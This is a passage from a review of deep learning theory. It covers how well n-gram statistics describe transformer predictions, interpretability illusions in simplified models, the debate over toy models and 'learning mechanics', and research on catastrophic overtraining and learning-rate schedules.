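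A large enough set of rules would match any prediction by luck. To check for this, Nguyen compared the model's full list of probabilities with the closest rule's, measuring the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two lists equal. On TinyStories, this share fell from 74% with one token of context to 27% with seven. It was 47% for the fixed rule. The fall shows that the match goes beyond the top word, but it partly reflects the larger choice of rules, since adding rules can never make the closest one worse.

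Variation between training runs helps to predict when a rule will fit. Nguyen trained the same model five times with the data in different orders. Where the five models gave similar predictions, a rule based on word-sequence counts usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare in the training text.

The best-fitting rules also became longer during training. The transformer's predictions first moved towards all the rules, then moved away from those with up to four tokens of context while still getting closer to those with six or seven. In a separate run, Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories until it overfitted. When he limited its input to the last few tokens, its loss eventually rose even on the training text. He concluded that the model was memorising long passages at the expense of what it had learned about short ones, and proposed using the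 rise in loss as a signal to stop training.

Model size made little difference to agreement with the best rule. After one pass through TinyStories, agreement was between 79% and 80% for models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters. All of these are tiny by current standards, and Nguyen considers it clear that leading language models go well beyond such rules. Writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request, for example, requires more than matching tokens to the training text. He suggests that rules about categories of words might describe larger models better, but did not test any.

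### Counting sequences of any length

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on $n$. Its method finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in a collection of text, then counts what followed it. A table of all five-token counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. Infini-gram instead uses an index that lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a sequence next to each other, so counting them takes milliseconds. The index for the same 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 10 terabytes and works for sequences of any length. The paper's indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total.

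The accuracy test used counts from the Pile, a collection of 360 billion tokens, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The method gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for five-token sequences. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

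The group then averaged these probabilities with those of neural language models, using weights tuned on separate text. This reduced perplexity on the Pile's test set:

| Language model | Alone | With counts from 360 billion tokens | With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | 22.86 | 13.58 | – |
| GPT-J, 6.7B | 6.51 | 5.85 | – |
| Llama 2, 13B | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

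The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the larger set of counts did better than the 70-billion-parameter model without counts. GPT-J also improved, even though it had been trained on the Pile, the same text that supplied the counts. Adding the counts would not help if a transformer simply stored them. Liu and colleagues also found that the counts were right more than 20% of the time on tokens to which Llama 2 gave very low probabilities, so the two methods make different mistakes.

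The combination is not ready to replace a neural model. A lower average loss on existing text does not guarantee better writing, and in preliminary tests the combination sometimes wrote completely irrelevant words, which then led the model off topic.

### Short patterns before long ones

Nguyen's finding that simple rules fit best early in training is part of a broader pattern. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, using artificial text to separate short patterns from everything else in language. They generated one set of sequences from word frequencies alone and another from bigram counts, then measured the loss of Pythia models on both sets. These models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and their developers published copies saved throughout training.

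Loss on both kinds of text fell until between steps 64 and 256, reaching its lowest point first on the text based on word frequencies. It then rose until about step 1,000, as the models began to predict longer patterns that this text did not contain, before falling again. Belrose and colleagues call the curve double descent, but they do not link it to an interpolation threshold. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. At about the time of the second fall, the largest model's loss began to decrease from the start of each sequence to its end. This suggests that the model was learning the artificial text's statistics from its input, though the evidence is only a correlation.

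The same paper connects n-grams with the means and covariances used in regression. Suppose one variable equals 1 if the first word is "the" and 0 otherwise, and another equals 1 if the second word is "cat" and 0 otherwise. The average of the first variable is the frequency of "the" in that position, and the average of the two variables' product is the frequency of "the cat". Single-word counts therefore correspond to means, and word-pair counts contain the same information as covariances.

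This let the group look for the same order of learning in image classifiers. They edited photographs so that the means and covariances of the pixels matched those of a different class. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned more than 40% of the edited photographs to that class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, the edits had much less effect.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same pattern across more than 1,400 saved models, including models with two non-transformer architectures. As training progressed, the models' predictions correlated most strongly first with word frequency, then with bigrams, and so on up to five-word sequences. The test sentences did not occur in the training data.

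They then used linear regression to predict the log probability that each model gave to a word. The inputs were the word's frequency, its five-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, these inputs explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share later fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half. The largest models already outperformed smaller ones on standard benchmarks during this decline, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models' predictions had come to depend on more complex cues.

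The effect of model size differs between studies. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models moved further from single-word frequencies and relied more on five-word sequences. But *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with five-word counts fell from 0.57 in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.44 in a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The 2026 study used different sentences and took its counts from Wikipedia, whereas Michaelov and colleagues took theirs from each model's own training text.

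*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a possible reason why training passes through these stages. It studies transformers that have to infer n-gram probabilities from their input. Weights that implement a shorter n-gram model are nearly stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero. Gradient descent moves slowly there, so a model can spend a long time predicting from short contexts before it learns to use longer ones.

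A model that learns short sequences first may still start with general categories rather than build up to them from individual words. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers learning artificial grammars first treated all members of a broad category alike and only later distinguished the smaller groups within it. A table of word counts has no such categories, so it would not capture this part of the learning process.

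### Looking for the counts inside the network

Agreement between a rule based on word-sequence counts and a language model shows that the rule describes the model's output on the text tested, but not that the model computes the rule. Any two good predictors of the same text will often agree, even if they work differently. For example, someone who has read all of a story up to "once upon a" and someone who has seen only those three words will both predict "time".

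In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained transformers for small sets of weights that would predict like a bigram model if every other weight, apart from the embeddings and normalisation settings, were set to zero. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the searchable weights were enough. This subnetwork's losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.63 for the full network. Such subnetworks still existed at the end of training, long after the full model had moved away from bigram predictions.

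A search like this can partly create the subnetwork it finds. Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks in untrained models, although these matched bigrams less well. Removing the weights is a better test. Without its bigram subnetwork, a trained model repeated a single common token, whereas removing an equally large random set of weights did almost no harm. The subnetwork's weights matter, but they may do more than predict bigrams. Most are in the first layer, which turns a representation of the current token into a representation of the next token, and later layers depend on this step.

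*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that trained models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia) also encode word frequencies internally, along a single direction. In Pythia, this direction appeared within a few thousand training steps.

Other evidence suggests that transformers do not simply count. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly. But when the n-gram model's probabilities were arbitrary, trained transformers learned them less well than count-based methods did. Word probabilities in real language are not arbitrary, and a network can use similarities between words that a table of counts does not capture.

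Transformers can also use statistics from the prompt, which Nguyen's rules leave out. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, can also use partial matches, giving more weight to closer matches. Older n-gram software combined counts from long and short contexts in a similar way. If a story introduces a character with an invented name, counts from the training text contain nothing about that name, but the network can learn from the story which words tend to follow it.

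### Agreement on unfamiliar text

Nguyen tested his rules on new stories and articles from the same collections, and Michaelov and colleagues used new sentences of ordinary English. Neither test shows whether the agreement would hold on a different kind of text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using proxies much closer to the original model than a table of counts. Each proxy approximated one particular network, as a linearised network does, but they made it by simplifying part of a trained transformer.

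They first trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to choose the closing bracket that matched the most recent unclosed one. They tested only brackets at least ten positions from their partners, too far apart for any of Nguyen's seven-token rules to cover both.

They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the second layer attends to, keeping only the directions along which these vectors varied most. On patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training, the simplified model needed only four of the 32 dimensions to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated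 how well the original model generalises.

Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The group made the second layer attend only to the token with the highest score instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new bracket patterns, but it did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

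Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was largest for tasks that need precise use of the context, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. After they simplified one attention head that seemed to do this copying, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in the other languages.

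Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable loss of agreement. Friedman and colleagues suggest that real code contains other clues to the right bracket, so an imprecise copy of the mechanism can still give the right answer. They simplified one component at a time in small models, and expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger differences.

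## Arguments over what a small-model explanation is worth

A small model may closely match a network without explaining its behaviour, and researchers disagree about how much small-model work is worth. Critics say that the field spends too much effort on puzzles that rarely matter in practice, and accepts explanations that fit only the curves that inspired them. Supporters see solvable models as the start of a physics of learning. Philosophers of science have long had a similar debate about when a simple model explains a real system and when it shows only how the behaviour could arise. For example, two simple models suggest different causes for catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining makes a language model worse after fine-tuning. Researchers can decide between them only by experimenting on language models.

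### Puzzles that rarely matter in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar criticise a line of work that includes their own studies of the effective number of parameters. They call double descent and grokking edge cases, meaning behaviours that contradict researchers' intuitions but rarely appear in practical deep learning. The main scaling studies of language models show no double descent, and grokking mostly occurs on small tables of arithmetic or in networks with very large starting weights.

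Their third example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy on its own. The evidence for it is good, but the standard way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so it doesn't save any training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis with Michael Carbin, has said he no longer thinks people should work on it as a research area. By June 2025, the papers that introduced the three ideas had more than 7,000 citations combined.

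Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that if a behaviour causes no trouble in practice, explaining it for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. But an edge case can become a practical problem. For example, developers who run short of new text and train on the same text many times, as Kim and colleagues did, have to deal with overfitting in models that have more parameters than training tokens.

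### The prime-number theory

To show how easily an explanation can fit a curve, Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd one. They rounded every weight in a network to a whole number and counted the primes. This count, which required no test labels, closely tracked test performance in a double-descent experiment and a grokking experiment, averaged over ten runs. One could then speculate that training favours prime weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

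The size of the weights explains the result. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight has to reach about 1.5 before it can round to a prime. In the grokking experiment, most weights start close to zero and grow later in training, at about the time test accuracy rises. In the double-descent experiment, the number of weights also differs between networks, which affects the total count of primes.

Many quantities change as a network trains or grows, and anything related to the size of the weights tends to change with them. A close match to one or two curves is therefore weak evidence of a cause, even if it holds across repeated runs.

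Changing the supposed cause directly is a better test. In a two-layer network whose hidden units set negative values to zero, multiplying every first-layer parameter by 10 and dividing every second-layer weight by 10 leaves all predictions the same but changes which weights round to primes. The number of weights that round to primes therefore cannot determine how well the network predicts. This rescaling also changes the sum of squared weights, so the same objection applies to explanations based on weight size alone. Weight size can still matter by affecting training.

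The gap in the effective number of parameters that accompanied grokking is, on its own, no better evidence than the match with primes. But the effective number of parameters is derived from the variance of predictions and also helped to choose between boosted models, whereas the prime count has no such derivation and has not yielded a successful prediction outside the two experiments.

### Using puzzles to test broader theories

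Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Jeffares and van der Schaar contrast narrow ad hoc hypotheses with broad explanatory theories. An ad hoc hypothesis accounts for one awkward observation and predicts nothing else. They compare such a hypothesis to a complete record of the calculations inside a network, which accounts for every output but reveals no general principle.

The bias-variance trade-off is a broad theory with practical consequences. It implies that researchers should stop enlarging a model once it overfits, which double descent calls into question. Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore recommend using puzzles like double descent to test and improve general theories. They want researchers to record exactly where a behaviour occurs, share their code, compare rival explanations and ask what each predicts outside its original setting. Such research needs little computing power and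 can often be analysed mathematically.

They also respond to the objection that curiosity is a good enough reason for research. They argue that most deep-learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually, and cite an analysis in which 96% of machine-learning papers appealed to performance and over half to real-world applications. Another objection is that researchers already study these puzzles for their wider implications. They reply that published papers do not consistently do so, but admit that this is a subjective judgement.

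It is also hard to predict which explanations will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar respond that an uncertain estimate is better than a random choice, and that research funding depends on such estimates. But in their own examples, they describe much of the practical value of these studies as a by-product, which weakens their reply. For instance, work on grokking led researchers to a numerical instability in the softmax function, which converts a network's outputs into probabilities, and to a more stable version. That benefit would have been hard to predict when Power and colleagues first reported grokking.

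### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from many of the same studies. In April 2026, they argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and named it learning mechanics. Mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, and gradients similarly move a network's weights through the space of possible values.

Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks and kernel regression to the hydrogen atom. Hydrogen has only one electron, so physicists can solve its equation exactly and use the solution to approximate heavier atoms. Simon and colleagues add that a complete theory of deep learning would also have to cover the solvable cases.

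The comparison with atomic physics is limited because it is harder to judge what a solvable model of a neural network omits. Physicists know the equation for heavier atoms and can identify what they leave out when they simplify it. Researchers know the rule that updates a network's weights, but nobody has a comparable description of the text or images it learns from. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will also need a theory of data.

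One of their examples shows how well a very simple model can work. The sharpness of a network is the largest curvature of its loss, in other words how strongly the loss bends in its most curved direction. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, so its sharpness is $h$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$(1-\eta h)\,w.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 15$, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so the weight overshoots zero but gets closer every time. With $h = 25$, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and training diverges. The boundary is $h = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

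When researchers train real networks by gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value. Cohen and others showed this in 2021 for three architectures and a range of learning rates. The one-weight model predicts this value without fitted constants, so the agreement is much more convincing than a similarity between two curves. But the model wrongly predicts that training will diverge above this value. Later work found that changes in curvature, which a quadratic loss does not have, make the oscillating weights move towards flatter regions. There is still no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

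Theory has also helped engineers choose training settings. An analysis of infinitely wide networks showed how to adjust the learning rate and starting weights as a network gets wider so that it keeps learning features. Under ordinary scaling, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider. Under the adjusted scaling, it stays almost constant, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The analysis does not fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

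Simon and colleagues set seven aims for the finished theory. It should start from the basic rules of training, be quantitative and make predictions that simple experiments can check. It should describe training, internal representations and final weights together, yet be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and have clearly stated limits.

Simon and colleagues expect the theory they want to fail in many small or specially constructed cases, which could well include some of the arithmetic tasks used to study grokking. Like Jeffares and van der Schaar, they want theories that apply to realistic networks. But they see no need to force a practical benefit into scientific work, whereas Jeffares and van der Schaar want likely usefulness to guide the choice of topic from the start.

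### Replies to sceptics

Some sceptics point out that decades of research have not produced a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that solvable models are too primitive to explain language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a complete explanation is a long way off, but argue that theories of individual parts can already help, for example with learning rates. This reply supports theories of training settings better than theories of what a language model knows or can do.

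Simon and colleagues answer people who care mainly about a model's high-level behaviour by arguing that deep learning needs study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Others expect AI systems to explain themselves before humans can explain them. Simon and colleagues respond that theory is already useful, that major advances will probably come from people working with AI, and that human oversight requires a theory humans can understand. The point about oversight would matter even if their forecast about major advances were wrong and AI did all the research.

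In this scheme, mechanistic interpretability is the biology of deep learning. Its researchers usually assume that each feature a network has learned corresponds to a direction in its activations and matters for only a small share of inputs. Learning mechanics could establish when these assumptions hold and how circuits form during training. Interpretability gives theorists specific mechanisms to explain, such as induction heads and the angle algorithm for modular addition. This division of labour is sensible because mathematics alone does not reveal what a feature means. Simon and colleagues note that nobody can easily write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using pixel values.

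### When an idealised model explains a real system

Philosophers call a highly simplified model a toy model when scientists do not intend it as a close approximation. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez gives Boyle's law for gases and Schelling's model of segregation as examples. He argues that toy models can help people understand concepts and possible states of a system even if they do not represent the system accurately.

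*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes embedded from autonomous toy models. An embedded model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. For example, an astronomer can use Newton's theory to calculate the orbit of a single planet round the sun, then work out how much the other planets would change it. Under certain conditions, an embedded model gives how-actually understanding, meaning that it explains how the real system works.

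An autonomous toy model is not based on such a theory. In Schelling's model, people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. Segregated districts can form even though everyone would accept living in a mixed one. The model shows that mild preferences can produce segregation, but not that they did so in any particular city. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that models of this kind sometimes provide only how-possibly understanding.

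Most regressions used to study deep learning resemble Schelling's model. Levi and colleagues' linear student generalises late without feature learning, and Wilson's polynomial overfits harmlessly without being a neural network. Such results can refute a claim that some ingredient is necessary for an effect, but they cannot identify what causes the effect in a transformer. A linearised network comes closer to an embedded model, because theorists know when the approximation becomes exact and experimenters can measure its error.

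In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that even a caricature can explain real systems if scientists can show why the missing details do not matter. Their main example is a model of a fluid in which particles move along a grid of hexagons. Real molecules do not move this way, but the model correctly predicts how the flow varies across a pipe.

Sums of random numbers are a simpler example of how details can become irrelevant. The total of 100 dice rolls and the number of heads in 100 coin tosses have almost the same bell-shaped distribution after rescaling, and the difference shrinks as the number of rolls and tosses grows. For fluids, physicists use a related method called the renormalisation group, which repeatedly replaces small regions with averages. Systems that become alike under this procedure form a universality class. For the fluid model and real fluids,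 the features that still matter are local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if the grid model explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain the grid model, which no scientist would accept. He adds that belonging to the same class is itself a shared feature, although Batterman and Rice deny that shared features are what make the model explanatory. He also sees no reason why an explanation based on shared features must explain why so many systems have them.

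*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* answers that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not use one system to explain another's behaviour. Without an argument that the details are irrelevant, the agreement between a caricature and a real fluid could be merely "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail". *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the renormalisation group cannot supply the whole explanation.

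On either view, researchers who use a regression to explain a language model have to show, beyond a matching curve, that the two models share the relevant mechanism or that their differences do not affect the result. Dey and Donoho's proof about model collapse shows something like the second for a wide family of statistical models, but not for language models.

Simon and colleagues cite other signs of universality. For example, image generators with very different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. This suggests that some architectural details matter little for that task, but it is no reason to put linear regression in the same class as these networks.

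### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied saved copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Its performance before fine-tuning kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test and 2% worse on science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version performed about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They did not find this decline in a model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

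The saved copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so those that had seen more text had also reached a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and beyond some point the added damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text.

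Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Choosing the best rate for each task prevented the damage only sometimes. For the model with 30 million parameters, very long pretraining worsened predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two of the six.

Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. The network has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, and component $n$ has strength $\sigma_n$. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ is added to every weight after pretraining, then in the idealised case learning component $n$ changes the expected loss by

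$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

This is negative for strong components and positive for weak ones. Suppose $d = 5$, $\gamma^2 = 0.1$ and the strengths are 3, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Any component weaker than 1 then does more harm than good:

| Components learned | Loss before noise | Expected loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.05 | 11.30 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 9.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 8.55 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 8.71 |
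| 5 | 0 | 8.95 |

The damage grows because the weights of the two layers are multiplied together. Before the network has learned a component, the relevant weights in both layers are close to zero, so noise in one layer has little effect on the output. Once the network has learned the component, those weights are larger, and the same noise changes the output more.

Fine-tuning works similarly in this model, except that it moves each learned component to the strength required by the new task. Suppose a component has strength 1 in pretraining but the new task needs 3. If the network has not learned the component, the component adds 1 to the pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning. If the network has learned it, the component adds nothing before fine-tuning and $(3-1)^2 = 4$ afterward. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained model can delay this increase in loss, but the network then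 adapts less well to the new task.

The theorem covers only the loss of earlier abilities. In the same linear network, longer pretraining should help with the new task if fine-tuning runs long enough, because fine-tuning can adjust only components the network has already begun to learn. The theory therefore does not explain why OLMo-1B also became worse at following instructions.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) proposes that the main cause of catastrophic overtraining is the falling learning rate during pretraining, not the amount of text alone. Sharpness can rise to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so lowering $\eta$ allows it to rise further. A sharper model changes more in each fine-tuning step and forgets more of what it learned in pretraining.

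One study used a simple model, a regression in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. The model started with features from an earlier task and was trained on a new one that needed only some of them. Training with large steps erased more of the unneeded features than training with small steps, although both fitted the new data almost exactly. Forgetting was also greater when training spent more time in sharp regions of the loss surface. In experiments on four language models with about a billion parameters each, higher learning rates during fine-tuning likewise caused more forgetting at the same training loss.

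Both simple models can therefore explain why longer pretraining leads to more forgetting, but their predictions differ when the learning rate is constant. In the linear network of Springer and colleagues, sensitivity should keep growing as the network learns more components. If the falling learning rate is responsible instead, sensitivity should stay roughly level until the rate begins to fall.

Rofin and colleagues studied SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), which were both pretrained mostly at a constant learning rate. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, a method close to the earlier group's sensitivity test. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly at the same point.

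The timing favours the learning-rate explanation but does not prove it, because developers often change the mix of training text at the same stage. Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. The controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues do not settle the question either, because the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, even though all the runs ended at a rate of zero.

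*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning-rate schedule in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Lowering the rate could give better results straight after pretraining, but models trained at a constant rate did better after fine-tuning, including when they had been pretrained for unusually long. The constant rate also left them in flatter regions of the loss landscape. According to Rofin and colleagues, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that controlling sharpness during pretraining reduces forgetting. These interventions are stronger evidence than the timing alone. A more direct test would be to pretrain models on several amounts of text, with and without a falling learning rate, and check whether forgetting grows with the amount of text in both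 cases.

The damage from overtraining also depends on how fine-tuning begins. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared an abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual switch, and with fine-tuning that kept some pretraining text. Both alternatives reduced the damage while preserving good performance on the new task. Neither simple model includes a gradual transition, so neither can predict how much of the damage one would prevent.
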